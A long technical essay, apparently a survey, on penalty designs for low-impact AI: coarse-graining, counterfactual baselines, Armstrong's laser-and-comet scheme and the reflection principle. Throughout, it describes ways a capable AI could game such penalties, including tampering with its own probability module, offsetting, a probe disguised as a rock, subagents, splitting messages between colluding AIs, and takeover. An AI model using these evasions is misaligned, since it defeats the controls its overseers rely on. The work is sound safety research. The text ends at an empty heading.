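Coarse-graining is a way to ignore small effects without a bomb. It treats worlds that agree on chosen variables as the same world. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Each combination of values defines a cell. A world that contains the running AI has no exact counterpart among worlds where it stayed off, but both can belong to the same cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

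R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

The AI estimates these variables, and the designers never measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein think rough definitions are enough, as in their example of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong made the same point earlier in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. If "iron in the atmosphere" doesn't mean quite what the designers thought, it still helps as long as it picks out something in the atmosphere that a badly behaved AI would disturb.

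Other commenters objected that a variable in the AI's program is really linked to a sensor, and the AI could tamper with the sensor or with its own beliefs about it. Armstrong defended the method much as he later defended the comet design, by arguing that iron and position are much easier to define than love. His tolerance for bad definitions seems reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but it would be risky if a billion variables shared one flaw, such as all referring to reports on the same computer network. In the original post, he asked for varied ways of estimating the variables.

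Choosing variables with the right sensitivity is harder. Armstrong wanted them to be unpredictable under small disturbances, somewhat predictable under large ones, and likely to reveal misbehaviour, which he called a tall order. The AI's own electricity use can't be a variable, because it reveals at once whether the AI is on. A whole county's use might work. Suppose the AI adds 10 kilowatt-hours a day, and the errors in its forecast of the county's use follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000. The probabilities it forecasts with and without the AI then differ by a total of about 0.008 across all possible readings, out of a maximum of 2. If a better model reduces the standard deviation to 10, they differ by about 0.77, even though the AI uses the same amount of electricity.

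Physical size is a poor guide to which variables matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI that realises it has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human has a trivial impact by comparison. An AI that can't predict the orbits doesn't have this problem.

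The variables also have to reveal a takeover early, because an AI that has already taken over could set them to any values. Armstrong therefore proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that the AI couldn't avoid the penalty by taking over and then restoring the variables. A commenter objected that the world will look very different in a hundred million years just because people used the AI for something. The penalty would then be very high whatever the AI did now, so he suggested giving later times less weight.

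Armstrong also argued that it is easy to think of thousands of constraints, while an AI with an easy task gains very little from evading them. He said he wouldn't know where to start looking for a loophole. A commenter replied that this didn't support the design, because a system too complicated to have obvious flaws can still have hidden ones. He guessed that someone three standard deviations more intelligent than the people who set the constraints would have a 1% chance of getting around the constraints on each attempt. At one attempt every few days, he expected success within a year. Armstrong said he didn't know what to expect.

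### What the maximum misses

The 2017 formula has a more basic flaw than any single badly chosen variable. R can be tiny even when the AI changes the future completely. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall into any of a trillion cells without the AI, and into any of a trillion different cells with it. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a trillion, so R is one in a trillion. The absolute changes in probability, summed over all the cells, come to 2, the highest possible value.

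A larger μ doesn't solve this. If the AI moves the probability of just one of the original cells to a new cell, R is again one in a trillion. The penalty is the same for this tiny change as for the complete one, so no value of μ can rule out the complete change while allowing the tiny one. The difference between two probabilities can't be larger than 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein say that R has no upper bound.

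The maximum works when a takeover makes every variable predictable, because a single cell then becomes almost certain. This fits Armstrong's Deep Blue comparison, in which you can predict the outcome from the AI's goal. But an AI could control everything that matters to people and leave the air pressure in Dhaka to chance. It could even randomise unimportant details to spread the probability over more cells.

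Adding variables can make the problem worse. A billion yes-or-no variables define so many cells that the count has more than 300 million digits, and if the AI is unsure about most of the variables, every cell has a minute probability. Splitting a cell can halve the maximum difference but never lowers the summed difference.

Armstrong wanted a maximum because he reasonably worried that an average would hide a change in one variable behind a million others that stayed the same. The sum over cells already prevents this. If the AI is certain to change the iron content of the atmosphere, every world moves to a different cell, and the sum is 2 even if all the other variables stay the same. But the sum is also 2 for any other change the AI can predict with certainty, however trivial.

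Naiff and Goel offer a different formula as an example, the expected value of the largest deviation in any single variable. This handles the trillion cells because it measures how far the variables move. However, it compares outcomes, so it has the same problem with the hurricane. If chaos makes the variables in the two worlds vary independently, at least one of a billion will almost always be far from its baseline value, even when the AI has no impact that it could predict. Naiff and Goel say that a measure should count only predictable impact, but this formula also counts unpredictable impact.

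### Would the AI fight the butterflies?

Yudkowsky raised the best-known objection to coarse-graining in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He expected the AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought a huge penalty on changes to the world would obviously produce an AI that exerts a lot of power.

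Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the AI's smallest actions, down to the firing of a transistor, grow into large differences that move the world into another cell and so incur a large penalty. It also assumes that the AI can reduce the penalty by intervening and prefers this to doing nothing. Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the general approach but rejected this argument. He accepted that shuffling electrons might have large effects, but argued that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that a particular event will generally have about the same probability whichever way the electrons move.

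Yudkowsky answered with a story in which you ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a certain Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) ever halts. The oracle answers yes, the answer makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle infers this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

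Christiano replied that the sneeze may well be among the causes of the weather, but it doesn't change the probability of a hurricane, because countless other random events matter just as much. A commenter called wedrifid objected that this probability only reflects our ignorance, and that physically the hurricane happens without the sneeze and doesn't happen with it. The philosophy paper *Causation Beyond Manipulation* supports part of this, arguing that the mathematics of chaos is inconsistent with reading the butterfly effect as a change in the probability of a storm.

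Both can be right, because the sneeze can determine whether the hurricane happens without giving the oracle any information about it. Armstrong's penalty uses only the oracle's forecasts, so the oracle in the story has a reason to destroy Florida only because it "realises" that the sneeze saved the state.

The same reply helps with another difficulty, which the article *Low impact* calls chaotic permissiveness. If any small disturbance will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, the AI might as well steer the weather where it wants. This is a problem if the penalty measures the distance between outcomes. But if the penalty compares forecasts, steering the weather raises it, because the AI has to expect a particular result in order to steer toward it.

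### A thousand uncertain inputs

To make his point precise, Christiano suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR ("exclusive or") of a million events. An XOR is true when an odd number of its inputs are true, so changing any one input always changes the result, which makes every event as influential as possible.

Take a smaller version with 1,000 inputs, and suppose the AI is 99% sure of each. An even number of errors leaves its prediction correct, while an odd number reverses it. If each of n other inputs has an independent error probability p, flipping the remaining input changes the probability of a hurricane by

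(1 − 2p)ⁿ

In this example, the flip changes the AI's probability of a hurricane by 0.98⁹⁹⁹, or about 1.7 in a billion, even though the flip always decides whether there is a hurricane. If the AI knows all the other inputs, p is 0 and the same flip changes the probability by 1.

The result depends strongly on the AI's accuracy. If its uncertainty about each input falls from 1% to 0.1%, the flip changes the probability by about 14%, and at 0.01% by about 82%. A moderate improvement in prediction can therefore turn a negligible penalty into a large one. But more inputs quickly offset this improvement. With a million inputs, the change is far too small to matter even at an uncertainty of 0.1%.

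Christiano thought the AI could trace such an effect only if it had nearly perfect information about nearly all the inputs. Wedrifid pointed out that, mathematically, the AI needs only some information about each of the other inputs, and the formula confirms this. If even one other input is a fair coin, its p is one half and its factor is 0, so the AI learns nothing from the flip. Otherwise, the change is never exactly zero. Christiano replied that with a billion uncertain inputs the change could be as small as 2 to the power of minus a billion, which he saw no practical reason to distinguish from zero.

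He also argued that the universe doesn't have to be random. Yao's XOR lemma, a result in complexity theory, is roughly that if computers with limited power have some difficulty predicting each of many bits, they can predict the XOR of all the bits only slightly better than chance. So a deterministic hurricane could still look random to an AI with limited computing power.

The model supports the chaos assumption for effects that mix with many independent uncertainties. The research project AI Impacts reaches a similar view from chaos theory, which can prove that some reliable predictions are impossible for any intelligence that is even slightly uncertain about a system's initial state. If errors double every day, for example, measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. However, AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic process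 may remain predictable. An AI might not know when a particular storm will form but still know that its actions will make storms more common, and the penalty should include that predictable impact.

### A true answer with predictable consequences

Wedrifid then gave an example that doesn't involve chaos. Someone asks the oracle whether a particular Turing machine halts, and the machine is constructed so that the answer is equivalent to a proof of a theorem. The oracle knows that the machine halts. It also knows that the researchers will eventually use the proof to understand a detail of applied physics, which will lead to a new energy technology. Using its knowledge of psychology and economics, the oracle predicts a few possible futures, all very different from the one it is supposed to preserve. Refusing to answer may be even worse, because it would show the researchers how important the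 answer is, so the oracle intervenes drastically to keep its impact low.

Yudkowsky praised wedrifid's example and argued that one predictable effect is enough to cause the problem, even if many sneezes really are lost in the noise. He would have used the example of an answer that led a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the oracle would do everything it could to reunite the couple.

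Christiano responded by limiting what the penalty covers. The oracle writes its answer into a special register. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything else in the box, and after an hour they take out the register and read it. The penalty applies only to the world outside the box during that hour. The theorem, the energy technology and the breakup all come later, so the oracle has no incentive to prevent them. During the hour, its only effects outside should be tiny electrical disturbances that it can't predict. It could try to send out agents that wait for an hour before taking over, but Christiano thought this would be hard to do without predictably affecting the outside world.

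Another reply in the thread addressed the claim that refusing would reveal too much. In Armstrong's set-up, a random event can also erase the answer. If the AI chooses to output nothing and the operators destroy all traces of its reasoning, people respond as they would to an accidental erasure. The AI therefore gets no penalty for refusing, and in wedrifid's case it could stay silent.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's proposal amounted to an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a short output and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could see, none of the safety came from measuring impact. Christiano largely agreed. He described the proposal as a formal way of saying "stay in the box", and said he had pursued the argument only to show that butterfly effects weren't the problem. He doubted that anyone could prevent the AI from choosing a harmful answer, and he was more sceptical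 than Armstrong that a more useful notion of low impact was possible.

Christiano's reply therefore refutes the objection about butterflies, but it doesn't make the general design work. A useful answer usually has consequences that someone could have predicted. If the penalty includes them, a capable AI stays silent or looks for ways to offset them. Otherwise, something other than the penalty has to make the answer safe.

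### When ignorance pays

A penalty that counts only predictable effects also gives the AI a reason to predict badly. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI could alter its world model to make its impact look low. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because the altered model would help the AI achieve its goals in the real world. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* gave the extreme example of an AI that changes its probability module to assign zero to everything and then optimises the universe without penalty. Armstrong had assumed that the AI could not change the module directly, but the commenter doubted that this would stop a nearly godlike AI from changing it indirectly.

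One remedy, which Armstrong mentioned in the post, is to define the penalty using the original code of the probability module. The AI would then gain nothing by damaging the copy it uses for planning. The commenter added that it would no longer matter if the AI learned to predict chaotic systems, since the original module still couldn't.

But this would remove the security feature Armstrong had praised. The penalty on the AI's plans would stay the same as it got smarter, so it would have no new reason to do nothing. Armstrong could also no longer argue that an AI that can't see the difference can't plan a takeover, because the AI would plan with its improved model while the original module calculated the penalty. Any effect too subtle for the original module to detect would not be penalized.

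## Comparing with a world in which the AI was never switched on

Armstrong's designs measure the AI's impact against the future that would have followed if it had stayed off. The simplest baseline would be the world as it was before the AI started, but storms, elections and comets would change that world even without the AI. The agent has to forecast the future without it while it is running, so it has to reason from an assumption it knows is false.

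### A switch that can fail

Armstrong was wary of this comparison at first, and wrote in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* that it was "asking for trouble" to have a working AI imagine the universe without it. His design therefore has a master and a disciple. A random bit decides whether the disciple receives its code, and because that bit lies in the master's future, the master can treat both results as possible. A commenter preferred a single AI that would compare the world with a model in which a resistor took the AI's place. The reply was that it seemed harder to specify what could have gone differently in the past than what will happen in a future random event.

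By November 2013, Armstrong had gone back to the AI's own start, with the slightly unreliable wire as the random event. The chance of failure has to be real because of how conditional probability works:

P(S|¬X) = P(S and ¬X) / P(¬X)

If the switch could never fail, the probability of a recession given a failure would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Any chance of failure above zero avoids this problem. For example, if the switch fails once in a million runs, and one run in two million has both a failed switch and a later recession, the probability of a recession given a failure is one half. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore set the probability of X close to 1, since people who have built an AI will want to use it.

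Using an event also avoids having to define the AI's identity. In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), Armstrong made this point about another use of the switch. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate, where each helps the other because it expects the other to reason in the same way. In his example, one AI values paperclips and the other values staples. Each can make either one item that it values or ten that the other values, so if both cooperate, each gets ten. Armstrong then changes the paperclip AI's utility from p to p − E(p|¬X), which subtracts the paperclips it would expect if it had never come on. The staple AI can't tell whether its partner exists, so it would make ten paperclips even if the paperclip AI had never come on. Cooperation is now worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the paperclip AI, while making its own paperclip is worth 1 − 0 = 1, so the trade no longer happens.

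A reader objected that this only moves the difficulty of defining "I" into the definition of X, since X is about the activation of a particular AI. Armstrong replied that events seemed much easier to define than identity. X could be roughly the event that a button press turns on the AI, with a tiny chance of failure. This also makes the alternative world fairly definite, since the building, the staff and the machine are there and only the signal is missing. "The AI doesn't exist" is less definite because it could also describe a world in which nobody funded the laboratory.

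### The people who find it off

People in the baseline world have just seen something very unlikely. In *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015), Armstrong worried that they might decide all their models of the world were wrong and behave erratically, or that they might simply turn the AI on again. If the restarted AI would take over the world, both forecasts include a takeover, and the penalty does little to discourage one.

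His repair sends the signal through two stages. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second, which is the real X, almost always does. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal. If the second stage fails once in a million times, anyone who finds the AI off will be about 99.99% sure that the first stage was responsible. A one-in-a-hundred failure gives people no reason to abandon their model of reality, and it is likely enough that they will plan for it, for instance by committing beforehand not to try again. The AI knows about both stages and still uses ¬X as its baseline, but the people in that baseline behave as if the failure were an ordinary one.

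This works only if the AI can predict how the staff will react, so forecasting the baseline requires some knowledge of psychology as well as of physics and position.

### The ban on anthropic reasoning

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists to reason. An AI that reasoned this way could argue that since it is thinking, the switch must have worked. It would then assign ¬X a probability of zero, which would again leave the baseline forecast undefined. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong therefore bans such reasoning. Both forecasts start from B, the background knowledge about the world before the AI was switched on; one adds X and the other adds ¬X.

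He thought this should work if P and P′ can simulate physics, because a blocked signal is an ordinary physical situation with its own consequences. Similarly, people can work out how their town would have developed if their parents had never met, without doubting that they exist. The ban is also needed for reasoning about the ideal estimator P. Because P never exists, an AI that could consider only worlds containing the reasoner couldn't consider what P would conclude.

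One reader looked for a way around the ban. The AI could adopt the rule of sending a certain extremely improbable message if and only if it doesn't already see that message on the output channel. It sends the message and then sees it there. Under its rule, it can't have been the sender, so it concludes that the gas typed the message, that the switch failed, and that it is some other AI, which the penalty doesn't cover. Alternatively, the AI could aim the laser at the wire beyond the switch, so that the beam restarts it without X.

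Armstrong answered that this sounded like the anthropic reasoning he had banned. That seems right for the message trick, where the AI infers how it started from the fact that it is running. The laser trick is different because it physically restarts the AI. The coordinates cause the restart, so it would also happen if the gas had typed them. The penalty therefore wouldn't apply, and only a check on the message itself could prevent the restart.

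The same reader proposed leaving the AI's existence out of the comparison. The AI would have to return the contents of its room to their original state, and the baseline would be the future that follows if those contents never change. Armstrong said he would think about it, but that for the moment it didn't seem to add much to X and ¬X.

### Evidence and effects

"The world given ¬X" can mean either the world as it probably is if we learn that the switch failed, or the world that would result if something blocked the signal. The two differ whenever the switch's failure is evidence about what caused it.

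Suppose half of all signal failures come from random motion in the gas and half from solar storms that also black out several cities. A storm always blocks the signal, so if the AI is on, there was no storm. But given ¬X, the probability of a blackout is one half. An AI that changes nothing will leave a future with no sign of a blackout, and under P that future is twice as likely given X as given ¬X. The penalty ratio is therefore 2, even though the AI has had no impact. The AI could reduce the ratio to its minimum of 1 by faking the evidence of a blackout half the time.

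The problem disappears if the AI calculates the effects of blocking the signal, because blocking it doesn't cause blackouts in cities. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that such counterfactual suppositions may be better for anyone interested in X's causal consequences, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The designers can also make the two readings agree by choosing a source of noise unrelated to anything else that matters. The causal reading would matter more once the AI sends a message.

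Neither reading lets the AI compare complete worlds directly. The natural tool would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new models. Here it would be

D = Σ P(w|¬X) log [ P(w|¬X) / P(w|X) ]

where the sum runs over all worlds w. A complete description of a world includes whether the switch worked. Any world that is possible given ¬X therefore has a probability of zero given X, the fraction divides by zero, and D is infinite. It is infinite whether the AI makes one paperclip or converts the galaxy, so it can't help the AI choose between them.

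Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a bounded divergence instead, but leave open whether it would work. The sum of squared differences in probability is a simple example, but like the maximum over cells, it has the weakness of measuring only how concentrated the future has become. As Armstrong and Levinstein say of abstract comparisons in general, an AI might produce a distribution with the right formal features in a world that it has optimised for its goal.

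Coarse-graining and the future slice avoid the infinity by leaving the switch out of the comparison. The slice S contains only what is left after fifty years, and with enough noise, the same S could follow whether or not the AI was switched on.

### A message typed by random gas

The output channel brings the difficulty back. Both forecasts in the comet design take the message as given, so the agent has to make sense of P(S|¬X,O), the future given that the AI was off and the noisy gas typed the correct coordinates anyway. The chance of this is easy to calculate. A 100-byte message has 800 bits, and 2⁸⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, so the chance is roughly 1 in 10²⁴¹. For a kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, it is about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶. (A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* gave 1 in 10²⁷³⁰⁶, which is a miscalculation.)

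Conditioning works with any probability above zero, however small, but other explanations may be less improbable than the gas. Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Armstrong that someone who knew the switch had failed and then saw a coherent message would think the AI had come on in some other way, perhaps because of a passing cosmic ray, rather than attribute the message to the gas. Even if the chance of that is only 1 in 10⁵⁰, the cosmic ray is still 10¹⁹¹ times more likely than the gas after a correct 100-byte message. The forecast meant to describe a world without the AI then describes one where it is running. If that AI would take over too, the penalty no longer rules out a takeover.

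Armstrong's solution was to write the cause into the condition. He replaced O in the baseline with Õ, which stands for the same message typed by the gas and by nothing else. The penalty ratio becomes

P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

He thought this was feasible because P and P′ understand physical concepts. It also requires the AI to distinguish in its model between two physical processes that put identical signals on the wire.

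A later commenter argued that Õ doesn't go far enough, because the gas may not have typed the message by chance. Aliens who can control chaotic systems might have set its motion as a prank. The AI might be in a simulation whose operators did the same, or some unknown optimiser might have worked out the right answer and manipulated the noise. Each of these explanations is extremely unlikely, but much more likely than 1 in 10²⁴¹. The commenter feared that the AI would believe one of them and act on it. If it thought only its immediate surroundings were simulated, it might not mind destroying the rest of the world. It might also expect whoever controlled the gas to undo any damage.

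This overstates the problem in one respect, because the design doesn't require the AI to believe that the switch failed. Its view of the real world can stay reasonable, and only the baseline becomes strange. That is still a problem, because the AI keeps its penalty low by making the real future resemble the baseline. If the likeliest baseline contains a powerful being that tampers with gas, the AI has a reason to make the future look as if such a being had been at work.

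The commenter's first remedy was to specify that nothing had manipulated the noise for a "systematic reason", though he didn't know how to formalise that. His second was to keep the output extremely short, by turning a question with an n-bit answer into n questions with one-bit answers. The gas gives the right one-bit answer half the time, so a correct answer needs no special explanation. If the exotic explanations have a combined probability of one in a trillion and would certainly produce the right message, they become as likely as chance only when the message reaches about 40 bits, or five bytes. The commenter thought very short outputs might come close to solving the problem. However, a 100-byte answer would take 800 questions, and another reader had already warned that AIs working on parts of a problem could collude to send one large message together.

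The causal reading also avoids this problem. The AI supposes that the message is in place and considers only what it would cause, so it has no reason to ask whether aliens or cosmic rays produced it. The AI would need a causal model that shows where to cut the message off from its causes, but a wire with a gas at one end and a laser at the other is a fairly easy place to cut.

### A lucky stock tip

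Armstrong and Levinstein also try to make the message less surprising. They put something else in the box that could have written it, such as a person, a chatbot or a program that picks random messages from the internet. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI was on. But the AI can now best keep its impact low by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the chatbot.

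They avoid this by having both forecasts assume a later announcement instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector does so if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, this announcement has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so luck alone could explain it. The AI has to make the world resemble one in which the random pick happened to win. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump" because it makes an outcome likely that people had some chance of reaching anyway. The method works better for picking a stock than for aiming at a comet, since random coordinates would almost never hit.

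### Alice and Bob aim a laser

Armstrong felt that an output channel was cheating. In *High impact from low impact*, a post from April 2015, he first proposed splitting the laser's coordinates between two AIs that each assume the other is off. The later paper calls them Alice, who supplies x, and Bob, who supplies y, and gives each its own unreliable switch. (In the post, an AI counts as "off" if something scrambles its signal.)

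Alice's goal ignores every world in which Bob is on. Her expected utility is

P(Bob on) × c + P(Bob off) × E(u − μR | Bob off)

where c is a constant. Nothing she does changes the first term, so she chooses whatever is best if Bob is off, even if she is almost certain that he is on. With Bob off, the laser would miss anyway, so giving the correct x costs her almost no penalty. Bob reasons in the same way about y. Both are almost certainly on, so the laser fires correctly and the Earth survives.

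A reader objected that Alice must allow some chance that people will get the right y-coordinate elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the size of that chance. Suppose there are a million possible settings for y and a random one replaces Bob's answer. Alice's coordinate then raises the chance of a hit to one in a million. If R adds up the changes in probability, R is 0.000002, and with μ at 10 the penalty is negligible. But if Alice assigns a 10% chance to astronomers finding y themselves, R is about 0.2 and the penalty is 2. If u is at most 1, this penalty is larger than any gain from the task, so she stays silent.

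Another reader noticed that in the scheme's baseline, Bob is off and the asteroid hits, so Alice needn't avoid any harm that the collision would wipe out. For example, she could start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and sell it only to people who wouldn't withdraw their money before the asteroid arrived. The asteroid then misses, and the investors lose their money. The reduced-impact scheme needs a baseline in which the laser fails, but that failure also means Alice isn't penalized for harm that comes after the expected collision.

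Armstrong himself raised the possibility that an AI could build a subagent (another agent that acts for it) that behaves well if the other AI is off and completely crazily if it is on. Alice's penalty covers only the case in which Bob is off. If the AIs are robots that can see each other, Alice must act as if Bob is off while she watches him move about, so she has to explain what she sees. She may conclude that it is a hallucination, a prank or a simulation, as an AI might when it has to explain the gas. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the robots' behaviour becomes undefined, and they don't expect it to include careful aiming.

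The trick also depends on several AIs being able to have a large impact together even though each has a low impact by its own calculation. This would normally be a fault, and Armstrong and Levinstein list it among the known risks of their approach. They suggest making AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no further problems remain.

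### Other choices of baseline

Later researchers mostly work with simulated environments, where an agent has a "no-op" action that does nothing. They don't need a noisy switch, because a program can run the environment with the agent idle. This makes it easy to try different baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines in small grid worlds.

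The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It needs no forecast, but as *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes, it counts every natural change as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, behaviour they call interference.

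The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, and is the closest to Armstrong's. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating, since he would have eaten anyway. In another environment, however, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts it back on the belt, which is called offsetting. An AI that cured someone's cancer would have the same kind of incentive to let the patient die afterwards. The comet design avoids this incentive for the comet because both forecasts include the coordinates, so the Earth survives in both.

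The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the previous moment on, rather than from the beginning. The agent is therefore penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. The rescued vase becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent leaves it alone. A direct comparison would miss delayed effects, though. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds, with and without the action, forward with the agent idle and compare what follows. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, still uses the stepwise version.

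Doing nothing from now on can be a bad baseline. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of a self-driving car entering a curve. If the car does nothing, it crashes, so steering counts as a departure from the baseline and the penalty favours the crash. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that neither kind of inaction is always a safe policy. Armstrong's baseline avoids the car problem if the AI was never switched on, because the car would then still be parked.

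The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for some offsetting that people want. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it when it leaves. Once the robot has opened the door, the door is also open in the stepwise baseline, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it. They therefore think some short-term offsetting may be desirable, but that reversing changes from long ago could do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

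*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests returning to the original inaction baseline and using the task goal to distinguish good offsetting from bad. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back, but it can still close the door. In the cancer example, u therefore has to reward the AI for the patient staying alive and well, not just for the tumour disappearing.

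## The reflection principle: estimating what a stronger reasoner would conclude

The penalty in the comet design relies on the reflection principle, because P′, the bounded estimator, has to predict what P, the ideal estimator, would conclude from the future slice. Leaving aside the output channel, the AI tries to keep this quantity small:

E′[ P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B) ]

B is again the background knowledge from before the switch event. A ratio close to 1 means that P barely distinguishes between the AI having run and not having run.

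Armstrong and Levinstein apply this test to a nineteenth-century Londoner with no surviving record, and note that the person's description matters. Nobody can tell whether Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that doesn't mean he had no impact. Asking about the switch event X avoids this problem.

In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong calls undetectability a sufficient condition for low impact, but one of his examples casts doubt on this. He suggests the AI could make people's deaths more pleasant without leaving any trace. It could presumably make them more painful in the same way, and the penalty would be no higher. A commenter also noted that the AI could simulate people without restriction. If simulated people can suffer, no trace of their suffering would remain once the operators had overwritten the AI's mind.

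### Why the judge has to be stronger

Human investigators can't be the judge, because the AI might hide its effects from them or leave nobody alive to investigate. If P′ were the judge, the AI could hide its traces by making their recovery depend on a problem too hard for P′, such as by encrypting its records with an ordinary key and destroying the key. P has almost unlimited time and can try every key, so the AI can hide something from P only if the information is lost.

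This makes the noise in S essential. A chaotic process may look random to an AI with limited computing power, but P has no such limit. Armstrong points out that in a deterministic universe, only the noise stops P from reconstructing the past perfectly.

P′ can't try every key, but it can know that P would succeed. Armstrong has this sort of estimate in mind when he assumes a reflection principle. P′ might also estimate how much better P would be at some task. But the penalty requires more than these general comparisons. For each action, P′ has to forecast which slices might result and estimate the probability P would assign to each slice given X and given ¬X. This is easy in extreme cases, since P would obviously notice a galaxy full of the AI's probes, but subtler effects require numerical estimates.

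One reader argued that P was essentially omniscient, so the AI would expect it to answer 0 or 1 to any question about the past. Armstrong replied that P receives only partial, noisy information, and that even an omniscient P would cause no problem as long as P′ estimated its output reasonably. The second reply is weaker, because if P could always determine whether the AI had run, a reasonable estimate from P′ would reflect this, and the expected ratio would be enormous whatever the AI did. So the noise has to hide harmless activity without hiding a takeover. Armstrong suggested adding less noise further from Earth, so that what happened in the AI's room would be obscured while probes and escaping light stayed visible.

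### What the penalty measures

Write p(s) for the probability that P gives a slice s if the AI was on, and q(s) for its probability if the AI was off. Suppose that the AI is on and that P′ is calibrated to P, which means here that it gives each slice the weight p(s). The expected ratio is then

Σ p(s) × p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s)²/q(s)

This is closely related to a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the chi-squared divergence:

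χ² = Σ (p(s) − q(s))²/q(s)

Expanding the square gives Σ p²/q − 2Σ p + Σ q. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so χ² is Σ p²/q − 1, and therefore

E′[ P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B) ] = 1 + χ²

No term in χ² can be negative, so the penalty is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when every slice is as likely with the AI as without it.

Suppose P can check only whether a certain moon rock lies face up, and that the chance that it does is 0.5 without the AI. If the AI's activity raises the chance to 0.6, the expected ratio is 0.36/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 1.04. If it raises the chance to 0.99, the expected ratio is about 1.96.

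The penalty can be much larger when the AI causes something that would have been very unlikely without it. This helps address a weakness in the February 2013 design, which added up changes in probability and so hardly penalized a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Suppose the traces of such a disaster would have a probability of one in a trillion without the AI. Those traces then add (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻¹² = 1 to the expected ratio. If u can't exceed 1 and μ is 1, the added penalty is as large as the most the AI could gain from the task. If the AI could produce a slice that was impossible without it, the penalty would be infinite, which the noise also helps to prevent.

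Armstrong and Levinstein start from a different formula, the expected absolute difference between the two probabilities, E′|P(g|X,b) − P(g|¬X,b)|, where g is an event in the slice and b is the background knowledge. If g describes the slice completely, this difference can be tiny even when the future changes completely. Their maximum over cells has the same flaw, but the ratio doesn't.

The derivation assumes that P can predict what the AI would do, because Armstrong's formula conditions P only on the AI being on. In the earlier example, a scorch mark on the moon has a probability of one in a hundred without the AI. If P assigns a probability of one half to the AI leaving a mark, the expected ratio is 1 when the AI leaves the moon alone. Cleaning the moon to make sure there is no mark lowers the ratio to 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, so the AI has a reason to send a cleaning robot. If P accounts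 for the cleaning, the ratio after cleaning is about 1.01, and the AI does better by leaving the moon alone.

### When P′ misjudges P

Suppose the AI hides a probe in the asteroid belt, disguised as a rock. P would assign a suspicious rock a probability of 0.9 if the AI had run and 0.01 if it had not. The ratio of the probability of what is observed if the AI had run to its probability if it had not is 90 if there is such a rock and about 0.1 if there isn't, so the correct expected ratio is about 81. With μ at 1 and u no higher than 1, the penalty is large enough to rule out the probe.

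Now suppose P′ wrongly predicts that P couldn't tell the probe from an ordinary rock. It then predicts that P would give every slice the same probability with or without the AI, so it estimates a ratio of 1 in every case. The expected penalty is 1, the lowest possible for a calibrated estimator, and the AI launches the probe.

The same thing can happen even if P′ models P perfectly. If P′ has the correct ratios, 90 and 0.1, but overestimates how well the disguise works, it may give a suspicious rock only its natural probability of 0.01. The expected ratio is then 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0.1, which is again about 1. Weighting p/q by q gives the sum of p, which is always 1. So an AI that wrongly forecasts the same future it would if it had stayed off will calculate a penalty of 1, however good its model of P is.

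### Predicting P and agreeing with P

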